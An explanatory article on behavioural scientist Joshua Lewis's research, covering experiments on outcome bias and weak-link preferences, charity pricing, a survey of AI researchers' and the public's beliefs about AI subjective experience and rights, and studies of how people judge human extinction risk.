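# Joshua Lewis on beliefs about AI sentience and the reputational cost of risk warnings

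## Joshua Lewis's career and research on judgment and risk

Joshua Lewis is a behavioural scientist who studies how people judge uncertain outcomes and what makes them act, or fail to act, against possible disasters. He has been an assistant professor of marketing at New York University's Stern School of Business since July 2020. He has worked with the psychologist Lucius Caviola and others on studies of human extinction, problems that need many people's help, and how fear of blame can keep people from warning about an unlikely catastrophe. He also coauthored a survey that asked AI researchers and the US public whether AI systems could have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel from a single point of view.

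Lewis's March 2025 CV lists a first-class economics degree from the University of Warwick and a doctorate in operations, information and decisions from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania (Lewis, 2025). Joseph Simmons, a psychologist known for showing how flexible data analysis produces false findings, supervised the dissertation, *The Psychology of Improvements*.

Lewis's title is in marketing, but his papers are psychology in both their questions and their methods. Business schools employ many psychologists in their marketing departments, since buying, giving and insuring are all decisions under uncertainty. His NYU Stern profile page lists his research interests as consumer behaviour, managerial decision-making and global risk management. In 2019 the Society for Judgment and Decision Making gave Lewis its Hillel Einhorn award for the best paper by a new investigator. In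 2020 the Association for Consumer Research gave a best paper award to his work with Beidi Hu on why people prefer to improve things that are already valuable.

### Outcome bias and the experimental method

The Einhorn paper, *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020), starts from outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decider knew at the time. To measure this bias, Lewis and Simmons asked 403 online participants to imagine a raffle with 100 numbered tickets and a $200 gift card as the prize. One group imagined holding numbers 1 to 60 and buying ten more, 61 to 70, for $10. The other group imagined holding 1 to 30 and buying 31 to 40 at the same price. The winning number was 50 in both versions, so the first group won and the second lost, and the ten extra tickets made no difference to either result.

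The purchase was a good bet by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Ten more tickets out of a hundred add ten percentage points to the chance of winning a $200 card, which is worth 0.10 × $200 = $20, and they cost $10. The bet was equally good whether participants won or lost, but on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), they rated it 4.59 on average if they had won and 3.18, below the midpoint of 4, if they had lost.

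In this scenario experiment, participants read different versions of an imagined situation and report what they would do or think. They are assigned to versions at random, so the groups should not differ systematically in age, wealth or temperament, and a reliable gap in their answers must come from the difference between the versions. But the raffle winners also started with twice as many tickets as the losers, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of winning. The rating scale turns a judgment into a number that researchers can average, but a gap of 1.4 points has no natural unit and does not show how much money or effort anyone would give up.

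Lewis and Simmons also preregistered all nine of their experiments, recording the planned sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the main analysis before they collected the data. This makes it much harder to choose an analysis because it gives an exciting answer. They report two departures from those plans, neither of which changed the conclusions. Lewis had an early interest in preregistration. An older CV (Lewis, 2018) lists a workshop with Celia Gaertig that taught consumer psychologists how to do it.

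The raffle result concerns decisions already made. The paper's main question is whether people anticipate their own outcome bias and act on it. If money spent before a win feels better than money spent before a loss, people should find paying to improve a good chance more attractive than paying to improve a poor one, even when the gain is the same. Lewis and Simmons had confidently predicted the reverse, partly because a move from 10% to 20% feels like a doubling and a move from 80% to 90% does not, but a single pilot study showed they were wrong.

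They express the theory in a short formula. Let ΔE be the gain in expected value, E the expected value after the improvement, and w the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person puts on the prospective outcome:

willingness to invest = (1 − w) × ΔE + w × E

With a $10 prize and w at 0.2, increasing the chance of winning from 80% to 90% raises the expected value by $1, to $9, so the person would pay 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $9 = $2.60. Increasing the chance from 10% to 20% also raises the expected value by $1, but only to $2, so the person would pay $1.20. Someone who cared only about the improvement would pay $1 in both cases.

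In the laboratory test, participants chose, for each of 15 small prizes, whether to type the letters "ab" a set number of times to raise their chance of winning. They knew that the software would run one of the draws for real. For a $5 Amazon gift card, 110 repetitions would raise the chance either from 3% to 15% or from 85% to 97%. Across the 158 people in the analysis, the odds of agreeing to type were about three and a half times as high when the chance of winning was already good.

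Later experiments tested other explanations for that result. One was that people dislike discovering that they wasted their effort, which is likelier when the odds are poor. Lewis and Simmons therefore promised a new group of participants that they would always learn whether their choice had changed the result. The preference persisted, although it was smaller. Another explanation was that people are more sensitive to differences between high probabilities. If so, the prices they would pay to enter an 80% draw and a 90% draw should differ more than their prices for a 10% draw and a 20% draw. Among 140 participants, direct questions about improvements produced a gap of about 45 cents in favour of high chances. The prices for separate draws implied a gap of about 6 cents, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

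The experiment most relevant to the later work on catastrophe used eight hypothetical high-stakes decisions, half of them about avoiding something bad. In one, a chief executive could pay for a lobbying campaign that would cut the chance of misguided regulations from 96% to 81% in one version and from 19% to 4% in the other. Participants were more willing to act when the outlook was already favourable, for both good and bad outcomes. The effect was considerably weaker than in the typing task. That may be because the choices were hypothetical, but the tasks also differed in what acting required and what was at stake, so the comparison is weak evidence for that explanation.

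The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from a follow-up with 373 participants. People who expected to feel much better about acting after a success than after a failure showed the strongest preference for improving good odds, and those who expected no difference showed no preference. This evidence is correlational, since outcome bias can't be randomly assigned, but together with the experiments that weaken the rival accounts, it makes a fairly strong case.

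### Weak links and charitable targets

People show a different bias when success depends on two things going right. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022; printed in *Management Science* in 2023) give the example of a payout that requires two independent events, one with a 20% chance and the other with a 40% chance. The overall chance is 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%. Raising the lower chance from 20% to 35% or the higher one from 40% to 70% would increase the overall chance to 14%, so a person who cares only about the payout should be indifferent between the two improvements.

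Participants preferred to improve the weaker link. In the first experiment, 252 people chose whether to do the "ab" typing for improvements of equal value, and they agreed 59% of the time when it improved the weaker link and 49% when it improved the stronger one. In the second, people still favoured the weaker link though improving the stronger one was better by one to four percentage points. The preference persisted in a third experiment that displayed the overall chance of winning. Lewis and colleagues propose that people focus on the biggest obstacle and judge any remedy by its effect on that obstacle.

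Favoring the weaker link makes some sense, because adding a percentage point to it raises the overall chance more than adding a point to the stronger one. But people favor it too much, mainly when they see themselves as fixing a problem. In an experiment with 840 participants, some chose which link to improve, and 64% of them picked the weaker one. Others chose between the two lotteries that those improvements would have produced, and they split evenly.

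The finding is consistent with the one about good odds. In the equal-value choices, both options give the same overall chance of winning, so prospective outcome bias favors neither.

The main weakness of this evidence is how many participants the team excluded. The second experiment aimed to recruit 600 people and kept 248, after exclusions for failed comprehension checks and rushed answers, among other things. The team had planned these exclusions beforehand, so it did not choose them to fit the results, but without the attention and comprehension exclusions the bias was no longer significant in the second and third experiments. Less attentive people often showed the opposite preference, apparently because 30 points sounds like more than 15. The paper therefore establishes a bias only among people who understand the problem. That group may well include people who manage risks for a living.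 Of 67 managers who read about a self-driving car project with two unfinished components, 87% chose to help the one in more trouble. Lewis and colleagues suggest that societies, which must get past several threats to survive, might likewise neglect worthwhile progress on all but the gravest. This is a conjecture, since the experiments involved either bonuses of a dollar or less or an imagined company.

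Lewis's research on charity concerns a similar gap between what feels worthwhile and what does the most good. In a working paper, *Ineffective Altruism*, Lewis and Small (2019) examined what happens when a charity advertises the price of one unit of help. They asked 389 people to imagine a fundraiser for anti-malaria bed nets at a train station, and randomly set the price of a net at a whole number of dollars from $1 to $10. People said they would give less when nets were cheaper, which makes little sense if the aim is to protect as many families as possible. A quarter of participants named the exact price of one net, and only 3% named the price of two. Lewis and Small reasoned that donors want a tangible result from their own gift and stop once they have paid for it. Their remedy was to advertise how many nets a given sum buys, such as five for $10, so that the price of a single net no longer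 stands out as a target.

The published version changed the emphasis from the good that donations do to the revenue that charities raise. Lewis and Small (2025), in *Hitting the Target but Missing the Point*, combined two online studies with a field experiment in a US non-profit's mailing appeal that covered 141,161 people. They found that the advertised price can be too low, which shrinks gifts, or too high, which puts people off giving at all. The field experiment matters because it shows how people behave when deciding about their own money, which a scenario about an imagined train station cannot. No comparable experiment is possible for human extinction, so research on that subject has to rely much more on scenarios.

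### The psychology of existential risk

An existential risk is one that threatens to end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Philosophers had argued for decades about how bad extinction would be before psychologists took much interest in what ordinary people think of it. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber began experimental work on the subject in 2019 with a study of moral judgments about extinction. In *Attitudes towards Existential Risk*, a guide for students looking for a thesis topic, Maier (2022) wrote that there was still little research directly on the question and listed nine people who had worked on it, including Schubert, Caviola and Lewis.

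Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre concerned with how to do the most good, issued several papers by Lewis and Caviola in its working paper series, and Lewis spoke at Oxford's Global Priorities Conference in 2023 and 2024. In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism awarded Lewis a $45,000 grant. The centre supports a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and argument, how to help others most, and many people in that movement regard preventing human extinction as a leading priority. Lewis lists the grant without naming a project, so it is unclear which studies it funded.

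By March 2025 the collaboration with Caviola accounted for seven papers on the CV that Lewis posted, and six of them had yet to be accepted by a journal. Two of the six concern collective action and unilateral decisions. The others deal with how people understand and respond to risk and uncertainty:

- "Communicating Tail-Risk Credibly", with M. Leonor Neto as first author, is about how to convey extreme but improbable outcomes. *Nature Climate Change* had invited a revision, which is a request for changes and not a promise to publish.
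- "Chance-Magnitude Conflation" is about people who are less willing to pursue a reduction in a low risk than an equal reduction in a high one.
- "The Hedging Paradox" is about cases in which reducing a risk itself feels risky.
- "Predictability Bias" is about the neglect of consequences that are significant but hard to predict.

The second of these seems to conflict with the 2020 experiments, in which participants were more willing to reduce a risk that was already small. Both patterns could be real, because the small risks in the older scenarios started at 7% or more, far above the probabilities usually discussed for rare catastrophes. The costs of acting may matter too.

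Lewis's public record on AI consists mainly of coauthored studies. Besides the survey on subjective experience, he coauthored a paper, led by Philipp Schoenegger, which found that AI can outperform humans at predicting how answers to different personality questions correlate. These studies measure what respondents believe and how well AI performs, so they do not show what Lewis himself thinks about AI.

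## What AI researchers and the public believe about AI subjective experience

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about whether AI systems could have subjective experience, how anyone could tell, and what developers and governments should do about it. They knew of no earlier published poll on the question among technical AI researchers in general. According to the paper's contributions list, Lewis, one of nine authors, helped design and run the survey, while coauthors analysed the answers and wrote the paper. NYU's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund funded the work.

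The team posted this working paper in June 2025 and revised it on 9 November 2026. The first version counted 838 members of the public. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which proposes a measure of how prepared countries are for sentient AI, repeats that number. The revision excludes thirteen of these people because twelve failed an attention check that told them to select 2021 instead of the current year, and one left before reaching the check.

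### Who answered

The survey ran from 8 to 30 May 2024. The team recruited the public through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies, and matched the sample to the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. It selected AI researchers at random from people who had published at leading machine-learning venues in 2022, and offered each the equivalent of $50. Of the 9,407 who received the invitation, 582 answered at least the first question, a response rate of 6.2%.

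The invitation email said only that the survey's topic had to do with AI. This avoided the most obvious bias a low response rate could cause, which is that people with strong views on machine consciousness would be the most likely to reply. But nobody knows what the 94% who didn't reply think. Of those who replied, 78% worked or studied at universities, 68% were 35 or younger, and 85% were men. Fewer than a fifth worked in industry, so the results are a poor guide to opinion inside the companies that build the most advanced systems.

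After some opening questions, all respondents read a definition of subjective experience that mentioned both perceiving (such as seeing or hearing) and feeling (such as pleasure and pain). They could reopen the definition wherever the term appeared.

### Forecasts

About half the respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist at each of three fixed dates. The rest gave the years in which that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Everyone also estimated the chance that no such system will ever exist.

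| Question | Researchers: median | Researchers: mean | Public: median | Public: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in 2024 | 1% | 12.5% | 5% | 16.3% |
| Chance in 2034 | 25% | 34.0% | 30% | 36.2% |
| Chance in 2100 | 70% | 61.1% | 60% | 57.6% |
| Year of 10% chance | 2030 | 2059 | 2030 | 2108 |
| Year of 50% chance | 2050 | 2101 | 2050 | 2179 |
| Year of 90% chance | 2100 | 2254 | 2075 | 2282 |
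| Chance of never | 10% | 28.7% | 25% | 37.1% |

The means are far from the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For 2024, half of the researchers answered 1% or less, but a quarter answered 10% or more. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The median therefore describes the typical researcher, while the mean also reflects the few who thought such a system might well exist already. The gap is even wider when the answers are years, since one answer of 5000 can outweigh dozens of answers of 2050 in the mean.

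AI researchers and the public gave similar forecasts. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only their estimates of the chance that AI will never have subjective experience differed reliably. People within each group disagreed widely. For example, the middle half of researchers' estimates for 2100 ranged from 30% to 95%. People also expected others to be less sceptical than they actually were. The typical researcher guessed that fellow researchers would put the chance by 2034 at 50%, but the true median was 25%.

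The agreement on 2050 deserves less weight because people asked to name a year could not answer "never". Someone who sees a 25% chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience can't consistently name a year by which the chance of one existing reaches 90%. Half of the public put "never" at 25% or higher, yet almost everyone whose 50% year was included in the analysis also gave a usable year for 90%. At least a quarter of the public put "never" at 70% or higher, so no year could match their beliefs even for the 50% question. The team also discarded years of 9999 or later, which may have removed some people who meant "never".

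To compare the two ways of asking, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers. On those curves, the AI researchers' median chance for 2034 was 30% when they had been given dates and asked for probabilities, and 12% when they had been given probabilities and asked for years. For 2100, the medians were 71% and 90%. Naming years apparently made people more cautious about the next decade and more confident about the century. However, the fitting method departed from the preregistered plan and left out 109 people whose answers no curve could match. For the long run, the original fixed-date answers are the better guide, since they let a sceptic say 5% for 2100.

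Wording also affected the answers. Before respondents had read the full definition, the team asked them when an AI system would be more likely than not to have each of eight mental capacities. The options were 2024, 2034, 2100 or later, and never. For subjective experience, 59% of researchers picked 2024 or 2034, which is hard to reconcile with a median chance of 25% for 2034. The coarse options explain some of this discrepancy, because anyone who had 2050 in mind had to choose either 2034 or 2100 or later.

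People become more sceptical when a question stresses sentience, which is subjective experience that can feel good or bad. In the same early question, 24% of the public said AI would never have subjective experience, but 47% said it would never feel states such as pleasure or suffering. Later, 254 researchers gave a median chance of 40% that AI systems able to suffer would exist by 2100, compared with 70% for subjective experience. The full definition of subjective experience also mentioned pain, so the emphasis on suffering seems to have lowered the estimates.

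Many respondents may also have understood the terms differently from philosophers, who often equate consciousness with subjective experience. Only 53% of researchers and 51% of the public said that consciousness requires subjective experience. Most respondents had probably thought little about the matter before, and both groups' median confidence in their own forecasts was just over 50 out of 100. The forecasts are better evidence of attitudes in 2024 than of what will happen.

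### Recognising subjective experience

AI researchers and the public both gave a median chance of 60% that humans would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience. About three-quarters of each group called the views of technical AI experts on the question very or extremely important, and nearly as many said the same of neuroscientists and psychologists. Fewer did so for philosophers of mind, who study this question (58% of researchers and 54% of the public). Policymakers ranked last in both groups. The public gave more weight than researchers did to AI ethics experts, public opinion and the AI system's own statements. For the system's statements, 48% of the public and 34% of researchers chose very or extremely important.

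The public and researchers differed more over which tasks an AI system would need subjective experience to perform as well as a skilled human. For serving as a therapist, 68% of the public and 43% of researchers thought it necessary. The figures were 61% and 33% for acting as a fair judge, and 56% and 34% for writing a book that captures the human condition. Fewer people in both groups thought it necessary for writing a bestseller (26% and 16%) or chatting convincingly online (31% and 21%).

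These answers matter for how opinion might change. Someone who believes good therapy requires feelings and then gets good therapy from a chatbot must either conclude that the chatbot has feelings or give up the belief. The survey can't show which choice people would make.

The team also asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI system has subjective experience before they would give it some moral consideration, meaning that it matters for its own sake. The median answer was 65% for researchers and 67% for the public, so the typical respondent would give no moral consideration to a system they thought had a 50% chance of having subjective experience. A quarter of each group gave a threshold of about 40% or lower.

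### Rights, welfare and policy

Respondents answered the questions on rights assuming they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. The figures are the shares who somewhat or strongly agreed that the system should have each right or duty.

| The AI system should... | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| have a responsibility to treat all other beings well | 81% | 85% |
| be held accountable for its actions | 74% | 77% |
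| have protection under the law from harm and mistreatment | 57% | 48% |
| be cared for and protected, as people treat their pets | 48% | 55% |
| be respected and treated the same as other people | 43% | 49% |
| have "computing rights" | 35% | 49% |
| be able to express some civil and political rights | 29% | 36% |
| have autonomy in its programming and be free of others' control | 29% | 33% |

Both groups were much more willing to give such a system duties than freedoms. They also agreed on average that it should behave with integrity, honesty and fairness. More people agreed than disagreed with giving it legal protection, pet-like care and equal respect. Autonomy and civil and political rights, such as voting or entering into contracts, drew the least support, and about half or more of each group opposed them. Respondents rated each item separately, so they did not have to reconcile holding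 a system accountable with denying it control over its own actions. Among these items, the groups differed significantly after the statistical correction only on computing rights, which include maintenance and access to energy, and that difference was narrowly significant.

In a separate question, 46% of researchers and 43% of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for their own sake. Support was similar for businesses (47% and 49%) and much higher for animals and for the environment (roughly 90% in both groups). For AI systems without subjective experience, support was 12% among researchers and 22% among the public.

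Researchers and the public disagreed most about policy. Each person rated a random seven of fourteen statements, including these ten about AI systems with subjective experience:

| Statement | Researchers who agree | Public who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 68% | 85% |
| Developers should implement safeguards only once such systems exist or soon will | 50% | 60% |
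| Governments should pass regulation now | 41% | 66% |
| Governments should pass regulation only once such systems exist or soon will | 38% | 40% |
| Governments should ban development and deployment | 15% | 31% |
| Governments should discourage development and deployment | 24% | 41% |
| Governments should encourage development and deployment | 29% | 24% |
| Developers should never build such systems | 17% | 41% |
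| Developers should actively try to avoid building them | 27% | 44% |
| Developers should actively try to build them | 41% | 27% |

The public was far more cautious than the researchers, but even among the public, more people opposed a ban (41%) than supported one (31%). Few people in either group wanted governments or developers to do nothing. Fear may explain part of the gap, since 59% of the public and 46% of researchers agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it.

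The large majorities for safeguards are less informative than they look. Among the public, 85% supported safeguards now, and 60% supported introducing them later "but not before". These positions contradict each other, and the figures add up to 145%, so many people must have been willing to agree with both. They were probably responding to the idea of safeguards and paying little attention to the timing.

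The statement also referred to safeguards against "harms and risks" without specifying who would be at risk. People could agree with it because they wanted to protect humans from AI or because they wanted to protect AI from suffering. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these motives.

In a short scenario experiment in the same survey, respondents imagined working in 2034 at a tech company where they had come to believe that the largest AI model might have subjective experience. Some read that the company had safeguards to make negative or painful experiences less likely for the model, some read that it had none, and some read nothing about safeguards. On a scale from −2 to 2, support for the project was about one point lower without safeguards than with them. People who read nothing about safeguards were about as supportive as those who read that they existed. Because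 the safeguards were clearly meant to benefit the AI, this suggests that people care somewhat about its suffering. However, a company without safeguards may also strike people as careless in general.

The researchers' questionnaire also contained experiments on managing the risk of AI suffering, which the team analysed separately.

### Comparison with other surveys

Specialists who study the question gave forecasts close to those of the AI researchers. In *Futures with digital minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, forecasting or philosophy. According to *A Future with Digital Minds?*, PRISM's recorded conversation with Caviola, they define a digital mind as a computer system with the capacity for subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues report that the specialists' median probability that such minds will exist was 20% by 2030, 50% by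 2050 and 65% by 2100. The specialists were also 90% confident that digital minds are possible in principle. The agreement between the two groups lends the forecasts only limited support, because people who choose to work on digital minds probably take the possibility more seriously than most.

Philosophers were more divided in a 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers. Of those who answered, 82% rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious. For future systems, 39% accepted or leaned towards consciousness and 27% rejected or leaned against it.

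Evidence about the public varies much more from survey to survey. In the Sentience Institute's 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, 24% thought it was not, and 42% were unsure. Caviola told PRISM that only about 23% of ordinary people who have never considered the matter think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. The public in the 2024 survey seems much more open to the possibility, with a median of 25% for "never".

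The form of the question probably accounts for much of this conflict. A person with no idea can choose "not sure" if the survey offers it, but may settle near the middle on a scale from 0% to 100%. Many AIMS respondents were unsure whether sentient AI was possible, yet on average they put the chance of it within 100 years at 60%, almost the same as the public's estimate for 2100 in the later survey. A median of 60% can therefore coexist with widespread uncertainty about whether sentient AI is possible. The choice of respondents also matters. In its 2024 wave, the Sentience Institute compared people recruited through Prolific with people recruited by the polling company Ipsos and found significant differences on some items.

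Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that a majority of their US participants attributed some possibility of consciousness to large language models. Live Science gave the share as 67%, but its headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, overstates the finding, since allowing that a model might be conscious is much weaker than believing that it is. The finding is compatible with the 2024 survey, in which at least half of the public put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed at 5% or more.

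Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used such tools more often attributed more consciousness to them. The AI researchers showed a similar pattern. Among those who used generative AI more than once a day, the median year by which they thought AI subjective experience was 50% likely was 2043, compared with 2050 among those who used it about once a week. The public's forecasts were not significantly linked to use, and neither study can establish whether using AI changes beliefs or open-minded people use AI more.

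If use does change beliefs, the answers from May 2024 may already be out of date, because people now talk to much more capable models. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a growing public readiness to see AI as conscious, but adds that people still attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things (citing Ladak and Caviola, 2025). The surveys it cites, from 2024 and 2025, can't establish a trend because they did not repeat the same questions with comparable samples over time. The November 2026 revision of the Dreksler paper can't either, since it reanalyses the answers from May 2024.

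## What people believe about human extinction and about one person's effect on collective problems

To answer questions about human extinction or AI subjective experience, people have to judge something they have never encountered. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, four in the United States and one in China, with 2,147 participants in total. Three were surveys and two were experiments that tried to change people's answers. Lewis is the third of four authors. The team first circulated the work in 2024 as a working paper, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*. Cambridge's repository holds a peer-reviewed manuscript under that title, and *Scientific Reports* published the final version in February 2026.

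### How bad, how likely and how important

In the surveys, run between July 2022 and March 2024, 66% to 70% of participants said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. Fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and the rest chose neither. The most strongly endorsed reasons for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die.

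The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. The median Chinese participant said 15%, but the difference was not statistically significant. About three-quarters of each sample gave a figure of at least 1%. These estimates are close to the median of 6% that 80 specialists in extinction risk gave in a separate survey. However, the wording of the question affects estimates a good deal. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. One of their own control groups, whose question listed causes such as nuclear war and advanced AI, gave a median of 12%.

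The team also asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the US and 40% in China. Of the 185 Americans in that survey, 71% gave a threshold above their own estimate of the likelihood of extinction, so by their own standard preventing it should not be the highest priority.

Yet 63% of the same Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. The two shares add up to 134%, so at least a third of the sample must have agreed with this statement while setting a threshold that contradicted it. Respondents also thought the world should spend a median of 11% of its income on reducing this risk, but believed it now spends 2%.

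In March 2024, a new sample of 251 Americans had to rank eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. It is easier to call an issue the top priority when you don't have to compare it with others. But the ranks for extinction had a standard deviation of 2.73, compared with 2.29 for ranks picked at random, so answers must have clustered towards the top and bottom of the list.

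### Two attempts to change people's priorities

The first experiment, with 1,000 Americans, tried to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. Half of the participants were first asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. They then answered the same question about the whole world. Starting with the city reduced the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Participants also weighed preventing extinction against five current issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to 3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). But here the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

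Coleman and colleagues take this as evidence that people do not derive their priorities from their stated probabilities, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Given the spread of the answers, the experiment could reliably detect only an average shift of about a quarter of a point or more. The city question reduced the share of people whose threshold exceeded their estimate from 75% to 63%. If only that 12% had changed their priorities, each would have had to move by about two points on a seven-point scale for the experiment to detect the change reliably.

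In the second experiment, some of the 568 American participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected-value reasoning and the rest did not. One exercise described a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but still worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. Of those who took the lesson, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use the method when answering questions about extinction. The lesson did not change their priorities or significantly change their thresholds, but it lowered their estimates of the risk, to a median of 5% compared with 12% among those who did not take it. As a result, more of the trained participants judged extinction too unlikely to be the top priority, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

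Coleman and colleagues suggest from these two results that priorities may be relatively fixed, but comparing the experiments gives some reason to doubt this. The control group in the first experiment leaned towards preventing extinction (0.54), while the control group in the second, two months later, leaned towards current issues (−0.68). Both groups came from the same recruitment platform, but the first had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, and the second had just estimated how likely extinction was. The samples may have differed in other ways, but the gap of 1.2 points suggests that context can change these judgments even though a lesson in arithmetic did not.

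### Whether 5% and 30% conflict

Someone can consistently estimate a 5% chance of human extinction, hold that preventing it should come first only if the chance reaches 30%, and conclude that it should not come first now. The threshold is open to dispute, and a simple expected-value calculation makes it look far too high. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. Under a 30% threshold, expected deaths would have to reach 2.4 billion before preventing extinction came first.

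Suppose someone would make saving a city of one million people the top priority if the chance of its destruction were 50%. The world has 8,000 times as many people, so if only expected deaths mattered, their threshold for extinction would be about 0.006%. Even after thinking about the city question, the median participant gave a threshold of 9.5% for extinction.

But expected value is used to compare actions, and there may be little anyone can do about even a large danger. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. If no affordable programme could achieve even that, a government might do more good by spending the money on hospitals. In the 2022 survey, 92% of Americans said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that people may believe this and still doubt that anyone can identify measures that work. This seems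 to be the best defence of ranking healthcare first, although it does not explain why the threshold should be 30% rather than 3%.

Discounting future generations is a weaker explanation, because the figure of 400 million already excludes them. People also care how long humanity lasts. In a research poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, the same four researchers report that people preferred a small humanity that lasts longer, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. A preference for relieving present suffering could explain some of the rankings, and the team says it did not examine this rigorously.

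There is also a philosophical objection that counts future generations in full. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that the more dangerous the future is, the less it is worth to reduce the danger. A simple model shows why. Suppose that every century carries the same extinction risk r and that each century humanity survives has value v. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r, counting this century and all those expected to follow it. Removing one percentage point of risk from this century alone is worth

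0.01 × v/r

In this model, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a fifth of a century's value when the risk is 5%, but only a thirtieth when it is 30%, because humanity would probably not last long anyway. Survey participants, by contrast, required a higher risk before they would put prevention first. The model's result depends on the danger persisting. If humanity could expect a long period of safety after one perilous century, reducing the risk in that century would again be worth a great deal.

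### Extinction compared with near-extinction

An earlier set of studies, reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), examined why extinction does not strike people as a special case. The studies adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

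The first step kills 80% of humanity and the second kills the remaining 20%, so the first is four times as bad for someone who counts only deaths. Parfit thought the second was worse because only extinction prevents all the generations that might have followed. Most participants disagreed with him, and Schubert and colleagues then varied the scenario to find out why. The table gives the share of people in each group who thought the second step was worse.

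| Version of the scenario | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, very good future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases over the standard version were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the US sample. The zebra and sterility results suggest that sympathy for the immediate victims draws attention away from the long-term consequences. The reminder result is the most informative, because the reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries while telling participants little they could not have worked out themselves. Many of them had apparently not thought about the long term until reminded. Among people who already regarded reducing existential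 risk as their most important cause, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking sided with Parfit even in the standard version, though the researchers recruited them partly through the effective altruism newsletter, where such arguments are familiar.

The 2019 results partly fit the later ones. If people think mainly of immediate deaths, extinction looks like one very large disaster among others. But even counting only immediate deaths wouldn't justify a 30% threshold, so neglect of the future can't be the whole explanation. Neither of the later experiments told participants anything about the long-term future, the one thing that had clearly changed opinions in 2019. No one has tested whether such information would change people's priorities as well as how bad they judge extinction to be.

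The two projects also produced different results about priorities. In an opening survey of 183 Americans in 2019, Schubert and colleagues found that people considered work on extinction risk more important to fund than areas such as education and healthcare, with an average rating of 5.43 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Five years later, participants in the other project ranked extinction sixth in a list of eight. The difference is more likely to come from how the questions were asked than from a change in opinion. The earlier participants compared extinction with other spending in a single question, in a survey devoted to extinction, while the later ones had to place it in a list.

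### One person's share of a collective problem

People who want to reduce the risk of extinction may doubt that they can do anything about it. In the March 2024 survey, participants rated how far different actors could meaningfully reduce it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a large extent). Governments averaged 5.78, companies 4.87, and typical individual citizens 3.04, the lowest rating. One citizen can reasonably expect to do little, but a small contribution is still worth making if it takes equally little effort.

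A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each person gains by not contributing. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* sets out the usual explanation for such problems, which is self-interest. In *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems*, Lewis, Srna and colleagues (2024) argue that even altruists may make them worse, because an act much smaller than the problem often seems to achieve nothing. They call the tendency to see individual action as less worthwhile than collective action with the same ratio of costs to benefits the collective action bias.

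Suppose walking to work instead of driving costs a commuter $2 in inconvenience and gives the city as a whole $3 in cleaner air. If 10,000 commuters walk, the cost is $20,000 and the benefit $30,000, so the ratio of benefit to cost is still 1.5. A selfish commuter drives because nearly all of the $3 goes to other people. An altruist who values others' welfare equally should walk, whether or not anyone else does. But if pollution costs the city $10 million a day, 10,000 walkers remove 0.3% of the problem and a single walker removes 0.00003%. The single walker's contribution feels like nothing, even though they feel the $2 of inconvenience in full.

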